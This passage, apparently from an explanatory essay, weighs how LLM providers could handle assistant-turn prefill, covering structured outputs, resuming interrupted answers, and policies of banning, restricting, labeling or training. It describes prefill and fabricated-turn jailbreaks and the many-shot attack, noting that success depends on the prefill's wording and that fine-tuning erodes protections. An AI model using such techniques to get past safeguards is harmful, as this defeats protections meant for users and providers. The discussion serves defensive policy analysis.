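| Get past a mistaken refusal | A clearer request | An override if the model still refuses |
| Study a rare state | None suggested | Control over a reply that is already under way |

Structured outputs are better than prefill at fixing a format. The developer supplies a schema, which describes the allowed fields and values. Systems of this kind usually work by excluding every token that would break the schema. If $A$ is the set of tokens still allowed, the software samples from

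$$P'(v)=\frac{P(v)}{\sum_{u\in A}P(u)}\qquad\text{for } v\in A.$$

A prefilled brace fixes only the first token of a reply, while a schema applies to the whole reply and can rule out the model's most probable label. Suppose a model classifying a review gives "mixed" a probability of 0.6, "positive" 0.3 and "negative" 0.1, but the schema allows only the last two. Their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. When the model later rereads "positive" without the schema, the label's surprisal is 1.2 nats, which reflects the original probability of 0.3. A structured reply can therefore look somewhat like inserted text to the model, even though nobody inserted any.

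According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, organizations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs in place of prefill on the Fable models, so they have to rely on instructions. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also reject requests that force the model to call a tool, which had been another way to control how a reply begins.

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a more precise tool for character reminders, a system message that applies to a single turn and then stops using tokens. A role-playing program could use it to remind Claude of its detective character every turn without filling the history with reminders. But the model still has to follow the instruction, whereas a prefilled name is already part of the reply.

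Resuming an interrupted answer is the hardest ordinary use of prefill to replace. If the answer involved no hidden reasoning and its tokens come back unchanged, prefill lets the model continue as if it had never been interrupted. Quoting the partial answer in a user message changes the context, so the model may repeat some of the text or add an introduction, and the program then has to find where the two parts join. The change of role can also affect the content. Tsui found that models correct errors in a user's turn much more often than errors in their own, so the model may revise the first half of the answer, which helps if that half was wrong but can spoil a story.

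Researchers outside Anthropic lose the most. They can apply for continued access to several retired models, including Claude Opus 4.1. These models presumably still accept prefills, but results from them may not apply to newer models. Outside researchers can put fabricated turns into a newer model's history but can't make it continue a sentence they started. Anthropic apparently can, since its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 compares that model's susceptibility to prefills with Sonnet 4.6's. Independent researchers can't check such a comparison through the public API.

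### Banning, restricting, labeling or training

A ban on prefill is the easiest policy to enforce on a provider's own servers, and it removes a powerful attack. But it doesn't stop attackers from fabricating earlier turns. A single fabricated turn seems to have less influence than a prefill, since Claude Opus 4.5 resisted fabricated turns more often than answer openings. However, an attacker can add many of them, and the many-shot attack on Claude 2.0 needed no prefill. A provider could stop that attack in its usual form by banning every assistant message it can't verify, but developers could then no longer present worked examples as earlier replies or bring in a conversation from another company's model.

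A provider could instead reserve prefill for developers it trusts. Anthropic already limits its Mythos models to approved customers, so it has a way of vetting them. Approval would suit researchers, who need unusual insertions and can explain why. It would be less reliable for a public product, because a trustworthy developer's software may copy a stranger's text into the assistant turn. The provider could also limit what ordinary customers may insert, for example to an opening brace. That should stop most attacks, since Struppek and colleagues found that success depended heavily on the prefill's wording, but customers couldn't use such a limited prefill to resume an answer. Permissions could also cover fabricated turns, but they can't be enforced on open weights, which anyone can download.

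The provider could also accept inserted text and label it for the model with a reserved control token. Labeling a prefill requires no signature, because any unfinished assistant message in a request came from the client. For earlier turns, the provider needs signatures or a stored history to tell fabricated turns from the model's own.

It is less clear what a model would do with the label. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, statements of authorship weakened Gemma's commitment to an earlier answer, but in Khullar and colleagues' study they hardly changed code ratings. A general warning made Opus 4.5 doubt its genuine answers. A label on one particular turn might not have that effect, but that would need to be tested. Labels would also interfere with research that depends on the model treating the inserted text as its own. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the labels out.

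Training is the only one of these options that stays with the weights when someone downloads them. But the owner of an open-weight model can erode the protection by training the model further, as happened with Gemma even when the training data was harmless instructions. Training against prefills may also not protect against fabricated turns. Anil and colleagues found that even training on many-shot attacks only raised the number of examples an attacker needed.

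The training would also have to preserve harmless prefills, and the recovery studies didn't test whether it does. Suppose a service receives a million prefilled requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A model that stops 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly interrupts 1 percent of the rest would block 95 attacks and disrupt about 10,000 ordinary requests. A ban on prefill would block all 100 attacks but also reject every ordinary request. The better choice depends on how much damage the remaining five attacks could do and how well substitutes for prefill work for ordinary users. Attackers who fail can also try again, which weakens the case for training.

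Even this training wouldn't settle how a model should handle inserted text that is harmless but false. A quiz program might begin a reply with "2+2 is 5 because" to get a convincing but wrong explanation, while a faulty program might insert the same words by accident. The model should continue the explanation in the first case and correct the error in the second. Since the inserted words are identical, the developer has to state the purpose elsewhere, such as in the system prompt.
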